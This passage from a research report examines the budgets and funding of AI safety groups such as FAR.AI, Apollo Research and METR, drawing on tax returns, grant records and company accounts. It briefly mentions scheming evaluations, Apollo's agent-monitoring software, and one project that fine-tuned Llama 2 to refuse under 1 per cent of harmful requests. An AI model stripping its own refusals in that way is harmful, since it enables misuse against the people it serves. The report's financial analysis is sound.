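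It is also unclear how the cap applies to funds that AI companies support indirectly. One of FAR.AI's main funders in 2025 was the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models. Whether such a fund acts on the companies' behalf is open to interpretation under the policy.

### Growth since 2024

FAR.AI's 2025 return has not yet appeared, so its later growth is visible only in announcements and grant records. It secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a technical AI governance team, support at least 20 fellows annually, and hold three large alignment workshops a year instead of two.

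One funder probably supplied most of the money, although FAR.AI called its funders a diverse group. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* records a three-year grant of $28,675,000 in September 2025 from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. If the total was only just over $30 million, this grant made up about 95 per cent of it.

Spread evenly, the grant comes to $9.6 million a year, more than FAR.AI spent in total in 2024. Adding it to 2024 spending excluding grants would give an annual budget of $16.7 million, although some of the new money may replace older grants as they run out. Fifteen more researchers would cost about $2.1 million a year at 2024 pay, and technology spending would rise by another $1.9 million if it doubled along with the number of researchers. Together these would use about $4 million a year, leaving about $5.6 million for fellows,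 the governance team and events.

Little of this will appear in FAR.AI's 2025 expenses, because the grant came in September and much of the hiring had not yet happened by January 2026. But if the grant was unconditional, most of its value belongs in the 2025 return, and FAR.AI's revenue will again be far higher than its spending.

FAR.AI has also started to earn money from governments. In late 2025 it won a European Commission contract to assess whether general-purpose AI models could help people cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, according to *From Discovery to Deployment*. The cap does not apply to this income. FAR.AI's main partners on the contract are SaferAI and SecureBio, and any fees it passes on to them will count as expenses in its returns and possibly again in theirs.

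## Apollo Research: tracing a London organisation's budget

FAR.AI has filed its own tax returns since it left its fiscal sponsor in 2022. Apollo Research, a London group that tests whether AI models scheme (covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend), stayed with its sponsor much longer and then became a company. No US tax return shows its spending in 2023 or 2024 separately. Its staff numbers and stated costs suggest it spent roughly $3.1 million to $4.6 million in 2024.

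### From sponsored project to public-benefit corporation

Apollo Research (2023) announced its launch on 29 May 2023. It began as a project of Rethink Priorities, a US research charity, and intended to leave after 6 to 12 months. At first it had not decided whether to become a nonprofit or a company. A few weeks later, in its funding appeal *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, it said it planned to become a public-benefit corporation (PBC) within a year. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests.

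Apollo Research's move away from its sponsor, Rethink Priorities, took more than two years. A new US body, the Apollo Research AI Foundation, gained nonprofit status in the last quarter of 2024, according to Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024). At the time, Apollo expected to leave Rethink Priorities in early 2025, but it was still directing donors there that April. On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving the sponsor and becoming a public benefit corporation.

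There is also a British company, Apollo Research AI Ltd, number 15289159. It sells Apollo's software for monitoring AI agents, according to Apollo Research's *Terms of Service*. Judging by its number, the company was probably formed in late 2023. Companies House, the British register, issues numbers roughly in order and adds about 800,000 companies a year, and company 14070094 appointed its director in April 2022.

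That earlier company, Apollo Research Ltd, is easy to mistake for the AI group when looking up accounts, but Companies House lists a sole director with no apparent link to the group. On the data site CorpSignals, the page *Apollo Research Ltd* combines a description of the AI group's work with the earlier company's one employee and £39,440 of assets.

| Legal form | Dates | Public record of spending |
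|---|---|---|
| Project of Rethink Priorities | May 2023 to about January 2026 | Merged into the sponsor's Form 990 |
| Apollo Research AI Ltd | Probably from late 2023 | British accounts, which may omit income and spending |
| Apollo Research AI Foundation | Nonprofit status from late 2024 | Its own return, for money it handles itself |
| Apollo Research PBC | Announced January 2026 | No Form 990 |

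### What the sponsor's return and British accounts show

Rethink Priorities sponsored seven projects in 2023, including Apollo and the AI forecasting group Epoch, and its return combines their costs with its own. The direct costs of all the projects it supported that year came to $5.1 million, according to Impala's *Rethink Priorities*. Apollo's share can't be determined from that total.

Grants to Apollo are hard to find for the same reason, since donors' returns list the sponsor as the recipient. In its 2024 return, reproduced by Siviq, the US charity Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative made the link clear by adding "fiscal Sponsor of Apollo Research" after Rethink Priorities' name. Without those words, a grant would appear to fund Rethink Priorities' own research.

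Every British company must file accounts each year, but a small one may leave out the income statement and file only a balance sheet with notes. For financial years starting since April 2025, a company generally counts as small if it meets two of three conditions: turnover of up to £15 million, a balance sheet total of up to £7.5 million, and up to 50 employees. The earlier limits on turnover and balance sheet total were about a third lower. Apollo had at most about 20 staff at the end of 2024, so it would almost certainly have qualified as small.

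A balance sheet shows cash, debts and reserves. If the company paid no dividends and issued no shares, the change in reserves is its profit or loss for the year. The balance sheet doesn't show how much the company spent. A company that earned £5 million and spent £4.9 million would add the same £100,000 to its reserves, before tax, as one that earned £500,000 and spent £400,000. Form 990 would show the difference.

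The British employee count is better than the one on Form 990 because it is an average over the year. Multiplying it by a reasonable cost per person would give a fair estimate of the company's spending, but would exclude staff employed by Rethink Priorities or the PBC.

### The money Apollo is known to have received

The amounts below come from grant records and from Apollo itself. None comes from a tax return or company accounts.

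| Source | Date | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, start-up costs | June 2023 | $1,535,480 | Grant record |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | By mid-2023 | About $500,000 | Stated by Apollo |
| Other early funders | By mid-2023 | Under $200,000 | Stated by Apollo |
| Donors on Manifund | From 2023 | $329,409 | Platform ledger |
| Open Philanthropy, general support | After June 2023 | $2,178,700 | Grant record |
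| Total | | $4.5m to $4.7m | |

Good Ventures' *Apollo Research* (2023) records a start-up grant slightly larger than the $1.4 million that Apollo had said it still needed for its first year. Open Philanthropy describes the general support grant as a follow-up to the start-up grant. Manifund is a website where donors fund charitable projects, and the donations listed in its *Apollo Research* equal the total that Apollo withdrew. Two donors, Tristan Hume and Evan Hubinger, directed $300,000 of that total.

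Apollo wanted a much larger budget, estimating in mid-2023 that it could productively spend $5 million to $7 million in its first year and $10 million to $20 million in its second. Hubinger worried that Apollo might grow too fast. Apollo replied that it had more experiments planned than people to run them, and that it could always pause hiring.

### Estimating what Apollo spent

Apollo Research (2024) reported spending within 2 per cent of its budget over two quarters, and the December update gave a similar figure for 2024. Neither included the budget itself. The best alternative is to estimate it by multiplying staff numbers by cost per person.

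In the 2023 appeal, Apollo put the yearly cost of a technical hire at $150,000 to $250,000, including salary, benefits, visa sponsorship, compute and overheads, and used $200,000 for planning. The true average may have been higher. Apollo also said it had enough money to support its existing team of six technical staff and a chief operating officer for about a year. The $2.0 million to $2.2 million it had received works out to about $300,000 per person. Some of that money was for new hires, so $300,000 is probably too high, and the estimates here use a range of $200,000 to $300,000.

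Apollo's full-time staff grew from 7 to 15 in the roughly eight months to May 2024. If growth was steady from the end of September 2023, Apollo had about 10 full-time staff at the end of that year. It hired five more people between the May and December updates, which makes 20 if nobody left.

| Period | Assumed staff | Staff-years | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to December 2023 | 7, rising to 10 from October | 4.5 | $0.9m to $1.3m |
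| 2024 | 10 rising to 15 by May, then to 20 | 15.4 | $3.1m to $4.6m |
| 2025 | 20 throughout | 20 | $4m to $6m |

The 2023 estimate is 17 to 26 per cent of the $5.1 million that Rethink Priorities' projects cost that year, which is plausible for one of seven projects. Over its first twelve months, Apollo would have spent $1.9 million to $2.9 million, far less than the $5 million to $7 million it had hoped for. The 2025 figure is little more than a placeholder because it uses the 2024 staff count. Apollo's interpretability team, one of three teams in 2024, does not appear in Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), so staff may have left as well as joined.

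These estimates also suggest the list of known grants is far from complete. Apollo had about nine months of funding in reserve in late 2024, or $3.0 million to $4.5 million for 20 people. Adding the estimated $4.0 million to $6.0 million it had already spent gives $7.0 million to $10.5 million raised since the launch. The known grants cover at most $4.7 million. The remaining $2 million to $6 million must have come from contracts and from grants missing from the table, including the one from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. If Open Philanthropy made its second grant after 2024, the gap is larger.

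Apollo named salaries and compute as its biggest costs but gave no split between them. Compute was probably the smaller, since Apollo's stated cost per hire of $200,000 had to cover both, as well as an office, travel and pensions. Apollo also didn't train its own models at the time, and Hume gave its modest need for compute as a reason to fund it. Its budget therefore grew mainly through hiring. Even so, Apollo estimated in 2023 that its salaries were between a tenth and a half of what the leading AI companies paid, and at the end of 2024 it still wanted to raise them.

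### Income from the companies it tests

By May 2024 Apollo had two commercial contracts. The UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) had hired it to build tests for deception. Apollo had also tested OpenAI's fine-tuning service before release and advised an AI company on its safety policy, but it did not say whether it was paid for either. By December it reported income from both governments and leading AI companies. Neither the May nor the December update included amounts.

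Unlike METR, which refuses AI companies' money, Apollo Research accepts payment for evaluating them. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and says that it generally asks for market rates. It does not accept fees that depend on the result, nor does it take grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.

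These rules prevent a company from paying for a particular finding, but they don't limit how much Apollo may depend on a few large clients. An evaluator that needs next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even if its fee this year is fixed. FAR.AI caps its income from AI companies at a tenth of revenue, whereas Apollo's published policy has no cap and doesn't commit Apollo to disclosing what share of its revenue comes from them.

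There is some evidence that Apollo does not simply approve what it is given. In February 2026 it declined to provide any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. It is unclear from the entry whether Anthropic was paying.

OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with four outside groups, including Apollo and METR, to examine its models from inside the company, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. Apollo will assign six people for four months, or two staff-years. At Apollo's earlier spending per staff-year, this work would cost $400,000 to $600,000, and probably more at 2026 salaries. Apollo will publish two reports, from which OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, according to UA.News'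 *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. These limits matter whether Apollo is a charity or a company. A fee would add a second concern, and the public would need to know the amount to judge how serious it is.

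Apollo's newer source of income is Watcher, which its British company sells. The software monitors AI coding agents and can block harmful actions. It processes trillions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) each month, according to Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk*. Watcher relies on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to grade the agents' actions, so companies whose models Apollo evaluates are also its suppliers. Apollo's spending on model access may therefore rise with sales as well as with research.

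### Why Apollo changed form, and what the public lost

Apollo said it became a public benefit corporation mainly because it expected demand for safety research and testing to grow with AI capabilities, and thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet that demand. Fundraising had been a problem from the start. In both 2024 updates, Apollo complained about how much of its leaders' time fundraising took. It also said it had lost potential staff because it could not make firm offers quickly enough.

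As a company, Apollo could sell shares. The investment firm 50Y led its first funding round, and the other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo described the round as oversubscribed but did not publish the amount.

In its 2023 launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Apollo Research had itself raised the main objection, writing that trying to maximise profit from auditing would create "obvious perverse incentives" and that full funding from philanthropic or public sources would be ideal. Marcus Abramovitch, who assessed the Manifund appeal, also preferred a nonprofit to a company that sold audits.

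Apollo's board is to have two "mission seats" for directors who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. In January 2026 the board had three seats, including one mission seat, and the second will be added only when the board reaches six. Mission directors will therefore hold at most a third of the seats on a board of three or six, and only a fifth on a board of five. Two ordinary directors can outvote one mission director unless the company's charter provides a veto. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Apollo describes mission directors as independent of the company and its funders, although Kokotajlo had been one of its official advisers since at least April 2024.

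The PBC also bought intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuation firm. The price matters because donors had paid for the work, but Apollo did not publish it. If the foundation was the seller, its return for the year of the sale should include the proceeds. If the sale went through Rethink Priorities, the proceeds may be hard to separate from the sponsor's other income. As of January 2026, Apollo had not decided the nonprofit's future, but said the remaining money would support its mission, for example through research on scheming.

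The public has mostly lost future records, because Apollo never had a full return of its own while Rethink Priorities was its sponsor. If the foundation had taken over in 2025 as planned, it would have had to publish its total spending, wage bill, technology costs and leaders' pay every year. A PBC does not have to publish these figures. In Delaware, where many US companies register, a PBC must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but the law does not require it to publish the report. Luthien, another AI safety group, used Apollo's arrangements as a reference for its own change to a PBC, so the same gap may appear in other groups' records.

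Grantmakers may still list their gifts to Apollo, since it expects philanthropy to keep paying for its governance work and some of its research. The British company must continue to file accounts, and would have to include an income statement if it outgrew the limits for small companies. But much of Apollo's future growth may not appear in those accounts, because it is expanding in the United States. In May 2026 Apollo had three people in a new San Francisco office, planned to have at least ten there by the end of the year, and was about to open another office in Washington.

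## Compute that others pay for

Apollo Research's spending is hard to trace because of its legal form, but compute that somebody else pays for can be missing from the accounts of any organisation, even one that files a full Form 990. A group that runs large experiments on free compute can report the same expenses as one that runs none. A low figure for technology may therefore be a poor measure of how much compute a group used.

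### How Form 990 treats donated compute

The IRS rule that keeps donated services out of revenue and expenses also covers discounts on services and the free use of equipment or facilities. However, a charity does report gifts of property as contributions, and may value them by any reasonable method, according to the IRS's question-and-answer page *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*. So a charity that receives servers as a gift reports their value, while one that has free use of the same servers in a company's data centre leaves the value of that use out of its revenue and expenses.

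In the closest official example to cloud credits, a hotel gives a disaster relief charity 100 certificates for free rooms. The charity does not report their value, because the hotel is donating a service and the use of its building. But if another organisation buys the certificates from the hotel and gives them to the charity, the charity reports them at market value.

Cloud credits work much like the certificates, since they let the holder use a company's equipment without paying. Free access to an AI model is similar. By analogy, the main arrangements would appear on the recipient's return as follows:

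| What the charity receives | Reported as a contribution? | Reported as an expense? |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for compute | Yes | Yes, as the charity uses the compute |
| Servers to keep | Yes, at market value | Yes, usually as depreciation |
| Credits that a donor bought from a cloud company | Probably, at market value | Probably, as the charity uses them |
| Credits or model access given by the company that supplies them | Probably not | Probably not |
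| Free time on another charity's cluster | Probably not | Probably not |

Leaving donated compute out of both revenue and expenses does not change a charity's surplus or deficit, but it makes the charity look smaller. For example, a group might pay $1 million in wages and use $600,000 of compute, with no other costs. If a foundation gives the group cash for the compute, the group reports expenses of $1.6 million, of which 38 per cent is compute. If a cloud company donates the same compute, the group reports expenses of $1 million and no compute.

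A charity may describe donated services in Part III, where it explains its programmes, but it does not have to. Audited accounts are sometimes more helpful because they can include these gifts, as MIRI's did with its free office space. ARC's audit for 2024 includes $455,279 of donated services and facilities. Some of that could be free model access, since ARC was still testing AI models that spring.

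### METR's free tokens

METR takes no money from AI companies, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it free tokens and access to models. METR uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

In March 2026, attackers stole one of METR's API keys, a code that lets software use a company's models on METR's account. Over three weeks they used credits worth about $600,000, according to METR (2026). METR lost no money because the company had granted the credits for free. But free credits also meant that METR had no natural limit on its spending, and it took a long time to notice the theft. METR's own evaluations also use so many tokens that heavy traffic and error messages did not seem unusual.

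Buying $600,000 of tokens would have raised METR's 2024 expenses by 7 per cent. The amount is four times what Redwood paid OpenAI for model access that year. A full year of use at the thieves' rate would cost $10.4 million, more than METR's 2024 budget. METR's own use was presumably lower, since it described the theft as a large increase in usage. The $600,000 is the credits' value to a customer, and running the models may have cost the company much less.

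METR's return is therefore weak evidence of how much compute its experiments need. The rough upper bound of $3.2 million on its 2024 compute spending covers only the compute it bought. Its use of models could have grown much faster than its budget without this appearing in the expense table.

### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research and advocacy nonprofit, lends compute to researchers at other institutions. Its cluster has 256 Nvidia A100 chips, which are used to train and run AI models. In 2023, over 200 researchers used it for 63 projects, according to Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which republishes programme descriptions from the Center's tax return.

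In a survey of the cluster's users, 70 per cent said their project would not have been possible in its current scope without it, and the other 30 per cent said it had significantly accelerated their work. People who receive something free have a reason to praise it, so the survey is only weak evidence of how much research depended on the cluster.

The Center's cluster programme cost about $2.8 million in 2023. This figure is public because the Center ran the cluster as a separate programme, and charities must report the cost of each of their three largest programmes in Part III. At Redwood or FAR.AI, compute is one of many costs within a research programme, so there is no equivalent figure.

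The cluster consists of 32 servers in Oracle's cloud, each with eight A100s, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*. The Center therefore appears to rent the chips. If all 256 were available throughout 2023, they provided 2.24 million chip-hours at about $1.25 each, including the cost of support staff.

At that price, the average project's share of the cluster, equal to four A100s running all year, would have cost a researcher about $44,000. One server of eight chips would have cost about $22,000 for three months. Both figures are probably low, because a small group renting a few chips for a short time would have less bargaining power than a customer renting 256.

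Experiments that matter for AI safety don't always need a large compute budget. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* lists a project that trained Meta's Llama 2 model, on a budget of a few hundred dollars, to refuse fewer than 1 per cent of harmful requests.

Open Philanthropy probably paid for much of the cluster at first, though its grants to the Center were for general support. It gave $5.16 million in November 2022 (Open Philanthropy, *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*) and $4.03 million in April 2023 (Good Ventures, *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*). It then ended its support with a $1.87 million grant, which it described in *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* as about one year of operating support. The cluster alone cost one and a half times that amount in 2023, so the Center would have needed reserves or other donors to keep it running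 at that cost.

The cluster kept running and supported 77 new papers in 2024, according to *AISN #45* (2024), the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reviewing the year. The Center for AI Safety (2024) reported that the cluster had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers since it opened.

By September 2025, the Center had narrowed access to the cluster and was accepting new outside applications only from researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. Schmidt Sciences supported a research competition that the Center ran in 2024, and it may now also pay for part of the cluster.

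Nonprofits and universities whose researchers used the cluster would not normally report any of its cost. The Center reports all of it, so adding up tax returns counts this compute once, whereas it counts ARC's grant to METR twice. But the total does not show which groups used the compute.

### Grants labelled for compute

When a donor gives money for compute, the spending does appear in the recipient's expenses, and the donor's records may state the purpose. In 2023, for example, Manifold for Charity, the charity behind Manifund, granted FAR.AI $400,100 for Ethan Perez's compute and other expenses. If all of it went on compute, the grant would pay for 37 A100s for a year at the Center's price of $1.25 an hour.

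The stated purposes of grants are a poor guide to total compute spending. Grantable lists 25 grants to FAR.AI from 2022 to 2025, worth $31.5 million. Only one, making up 1.3 per cent of that total, mentions compute in its stated purpose. Technology was 22 per cent of FAR.AI's expenses in 2024, so FAR.AI must have paid for most of its compute from grants with broader purposes.

Open Philanthropy has twice funded compute for the laboratory of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The first grant gave Hofvarpnir Studios $1,443,540 over three years to build and maintain a cluster, according to Longterm Wiki's *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research*. Researchers at CHAI, the Berkeley group that Redwood's critics used for comparison, were to share the cluster.

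In May 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,587,634 over three years for Steinhardt's laboratory to buy compute, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*. That is about $860,000 a year, 79 per cent more than the earlier grant. The laboratory has no tax return of its own, so neither grant appears in one as compute spending. The first grant's spending belongs in Hofvarpnir's accounts, and the second grant went to a state university.

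Hofvarpnir's grant also affects the comparison between Redwood and CHAI. If the critics' figure for CHAI's funding left out its share of the Hofvarpnir cluster, CHAI's research cost slightly more than it seemed. The correction would be small, since the grant averaged $481,000 a year and Steinhardt's laboratory was the cluster's main user.

Coefficient Giving gave the research group Epoch AI $600,000 for its "compute budget" in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. The thieves who stole from METR used as much in three weeks. In October, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch another $22.7 million for general support. Epoch can presumably spend some of that on compute, so its compute budget may be larger than $600,000.

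Governments and companies have also begun to jointly offer compute to safety researchers. In July 2025, Schmidt Sciences joined a coalition that planned to direct up to $20 million to AI safety research (Schmidt Sciences, 2025). Other members included the British and Canadian AI safety institutes, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The coalition offered grants, computing power and venture capital, so the $20 million does not measure donated compute.

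If two US charities received awards of the same value from this coalition, one in cash and the other in computing credits, the one with cash would report higher revenue and expenses, even if both did the same experiments. Cash from the British institute would go on the return's line for government grants, which includes grants from foreign governments. Amazon's credits for its own servers would probably not appear in revenue or expenses.

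### Dependence on the companies

A company that gives an evaluator free compute can stop giving it. The evaluator would then have to raise more money or do less research, so it has a reason not to upset the company. Public accounts don't show how strong that reason is, because they omit the value of the gift.

In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a fundraising post, Barnes wrote that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". For example, it gets free model access from AI companies and was willing to accept donations from their employees. At the time, METR allowed these donations as long as they made up less than half its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. It now refuses donations from employees of the leading developers but still uses free model access.

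METR could buy access to public models if donors gave it enough money, as Coefficient Giving did for Epoch. But METR also studies unreleased models, models without their usual safeguards, and reasoning that companies hide from customers. It can get these only if a company cooperates, so it would still depend on the companies even if it paid for every token.

METR said earlier that companies had given it compute credits and some non-public access but had made no formal commitments to provide access. It thought outside evaluators should have such commitments. A contract that guaranteed access for a fixed period would protect an evaluator from losing it after a critical report. OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo and two other groups in November 2026 are a step toward such guarantees, though Apollo's staff will be at OpenAI for only four months.

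There is some evidence that these relationships affect METR's work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), its pilot assessment of AI agents used inside four companies, says that the need for strong working relationships influenced the design of the process. METR gave companies a "silent exit option", which apparently let them withdraw without public notice. If so, readers could not tell whether a company had left because the findings were unfavourable. METR also removed some details that supported its main claims, and the report does not note every removal.

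METR refuses the companies' money and discloses any conflicts it cannot remove. For the pilot, it sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, though it made minor edits for accuracy in response to their comments. This openness makes the report more credible, but it doesn't remove METR's incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

Epoch accepts money from AI companies, including Google DeepMind and xAI, which paid it for model evaluations in 2025, but it looks for projects where it has full editorial control over what it publishes. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants would, so that it does not subsidise its clients, and promises to disclose sponsorship and data access agreements. This makes Epoch more dependent on company money than METR, but the fees are included in its reported revenue.

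METR could make its dependence easier to judge by publishing each year the market value of the free tokens it uses from each company. It put a price on the stolen credits, so it should be able to estimate the rest.

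## What grantmakers' records add

Grantmakers' records can show who paid for a nonprofit's growth and sometimes why, which its public tax return leaves out. But the records list awards, which can differ from yearly budgets by millions of dollars even when every figure is correct.

### What each kind of record shows

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety. Its public database lists each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. A short description often gives the grant's duration and sometimes its purpose.

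The database doesn't show whose money paid for a grant. Open Philanthropy lists its 2020 grant to MIRI at $7,703,750, but Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists the same grant at $6,243,750. The other $1.46 million came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, according to MIRI (2020). Adding the two entries together would count most of the grant twice.

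Amounts can also change after the award. Open Philanthropy added money to MIRI's 2019 grant in November of that year and updated the entry. It later reduced FAR.AI's July 2024 research grant. Some grants never appear in these records. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving money, counts 226 public AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025, worth about $400 million, but has no total for unpublished grants.

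Foundations and charities that hold donor-advised funds list their grants in their tax returns, which show payments by fiscal year. Good Ventures' return lists a $645,750 payment to FAR.AI in 2024, exactly the amount of an Open Philanthropy award. Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid FAR.AI $625,000 in 2022, the amount of the December award in Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)*. This was probably the same money, although the foundation gave the purpose only as "Sciences".

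The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds, mostly with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2025, twelve evaluators estimated how useful each additional dollar would be to each applicant. Tallinn decided how much weight to give each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts. SFF names the charity that receives each grant, so projects with a fiscal sponsor are easy to find.

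| Record | Amount | Date | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's database | Whole award, sometimes revised | Month of award | Often | Short description |
| Foundation returns | Paid in the year | Fiscal year | No | A phrase |
| SFF rounds | Recommended, including conditional money | Round | Only deadlines for matching | Usually general support |
| Returns of charities with donor-advised funds | Paid in the year | Fiscal year | No | Often just a category |

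### Matching FAR.AI's income for 2024

Grantable, which takes its figures from funders' returns, lists only $8.2 million in payments to FAR.AI under 2024. FAR.AI's own return shows about $23.25 million in contributions, or 95.7 per cent of its revenue. A payment from National Philanthropic Trust, a charity that manages donor-advised funds, would account for most of the difference, but Grantable lists it under 2025.

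| Payer | Amount |
|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $6,015,000 |
| Good Ventures | $645,750 |
| Players Philanthropy Fund | $486,933 |
| Founders Pledge | $367,304 |
| Packard Foundation | $300,000 |
| Vanguard Charitable | $222,985 |
| Three smaller payers | $157,451 |
| Total listed under 2024 | $8,195,423 |
| National Philanthropic Trust, listed under 2025 | $14,420,253 |
| Total | $22,615,676 |
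| Contributions on FAR.AI's 2024 return | about $23,250,000 |

With the trust's payment included, the two sides agree to within 3 per cent. Including it makes sense only if it belongs in FAR.AI's 2024 accounts. The trust's 2025 fiscal year ran from 1 July 2024 to 30 June 2025, according to National Philanthropic Trust's *The 2025 Annual Report*. The newest return on ProPublica's *National Philanthropic Trust* covers the same year, so Grantable's "2025" can't refer to a later year. But the payment could still have come in the first half of 2025.

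FAR.AI's balance sheet makes 2024 much more likely. It had $7.7 million in total assets at the end of 2023, according to Kindora. It spent $8.6 million in 2024 and ended the year with $19.4 million in cash and savings. Even if all its earlier assets were cash, it must have taken in about $20 million during the year, or slightly less if it left some bills unpaid. The other listed grants and its non-grant income account for about $9 million of that.

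Roughly $11 million must therefore have come from elsewhere, and the trust is the only payer on the list that gave enough. The trust may have paid the rest in early 2025, since FAR.AI was still owed $3.1 million at the end of 2024. If the promise was unconditional, FAR.AI would have counted the whole amount as 2024 revenue.

Some of the close agreement is probably luck, because the same comparison gives 96 per cent for 2022 but about 83 per cent for 2023. Over all three years, the listed payments cover about 94 per cent of FAR.AI's contributions. Small gifts and differences in timing could explain the rest.

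The match identifies the payer, National Philanthropic Trust, but not the donor, because the trust manages 20,561 donor-advised funds and its return doesn't show which one a grant came from. The stated purpose, "public, societal benefit", is a category the trust used for 16,255 of its grants that year.

Open Philanthropy probably funded most of the payment, because it awarded FAR.AI $12 million for regranting in June 2024. Two combinations of awards come close to what the trust paid. The $12 million plus the July research award, first listed at $2.4 million, comes to $14.4 million, which is within 0.2 per cent. The $12 million plus the reduced research award of $680,000 and a $1.7 million award for FAR.Labs comes to $14.38 million, which is nearly as close. With this many awards to combine, a close total is weak evidence, much weaker than an exact match on an unusual amount such as $645,750.

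### Multi-year awards and matching pledges

A multi-year award has to be spread over its term to be compared with a yearly budget. MIRI's 2020 award was $7.7 million over two years. Together with about $1.06 million still due from the 2019 grant, it came to $4.38 million a year, which MIRI expected to cover roughly 60 per cent of its budgets for 2020 and 2021. MIRI's spending averaged $7.26 million a year over that period, so the forecast was almost exactly right. Comparing the whole $7.7 million with 2020 spending alone would wrongly suggest that one grant had paid for the entire year.

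Redwood's largest award has the same problem. Open Philanthropy gave it $10.7 million over 18 months in August 2022, or $7.1 million a year. The annual amount is 56 per cent of what Redwood spent in 2022, but the full award is 89 per cent of its revenue that year. Longterm Wiki also lists a $1.3 million grant to Redwood in 2022, apparently from SFF. The two awards total $12.0 million, almost exactly Redwood's 2022 revenue of $12.05 million, so Redwood probably recorded the whole Open Philanthropy award as revenue in 2022.

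Matching pledges also differ from budgets because the recipient may never get the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) introduced them in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The funder promises to match outside donations up to a limit, at a rate and by a deadline that the recipient chooses. At a rate of 0.25, each outside dollar brings in another 25 cents.

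| | Total award | Early grant | Matching pledge | Rate | Outside money needed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $548,000 | $120,000 | $428,000 | 1 | $428,000 | 30 September 2026 |
| FAR.AI | $919,000 | $200,000 | $719,000 | 0.25 | $2,876,000 | 30 September 2026 |
| MIRI | $1,607,000 | $215,000 | $1,392,000 | 1 | $1,392,000 | 31 December 2025 |

METR was certain of only $120,000. The other $428,000 was a conditional pledge, which METR should record as revenue as it meets the condition, which could be in 2025 or 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists the full $548,000 as one grant and mentions the pledge only in the notes. The issue extends beyond METR, since pledges made up about $9.7 million of the $34.3 million that SFF recommended in the round. SFF's method encouraged applicants to ask for pledges by giving a higher score to those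 who did.

MIRI's pledge shows how the timing can be wrong even when the recipient gets the full amount. The $1.6 million MIRI counted from SFF in its December 2025 fundraiser seems to include the early grant as well as the match. To earn the full match by the deadline, MIRI needed $1,392,000 from other donors. Those donations and the match would total $2.78 million, more than all the contributions in MIRI's 2025 audit. MIRI therefore probably recorded part of the match in 2026, unless SFF extended the deadline.

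Two of the evaluators in that round, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI. They were in the main group of six, which accounted for $46,000 of MIRI's award. The other $1,561,000 came from a separate group of three who assessed applications for their effect on freedom.

### How few funders there were

The table shows the largest known grant to each organisation up to the end of 2025. It leaves out gifts from individuals, such as the cryptocurrency MIRI received in 2021.

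| Organisation | Largest known grant | Term | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $7.7m from Open Philanthropy, 2020 | 2 years | General support |
| Redwood | $10.7m from Open Philanthropy, 2022 | 18 months | General support |
| ARC | $1.8m from Founders Pledge, 2023 | Unknown | Evaluations |
| METR | About $17m through the Audacious Project, 2024 | Unknown | Testing AI agents |
| FAR.AI | $28.7m from Open Philanthropy, 2025 | 3 years | More researchers, a fellowship and a governance team |
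| Apollo | $2.2m from Open Philanthropy, after June 2023 | Unknown | General support |

Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $9.42 million through four grants in 2021, $10.7 million in 2022 and $5.3 million in 2023. Including the $3 million for Constellation, this comes to $28.4 million, about 80 per cent of Redwood's contributions over the three years.

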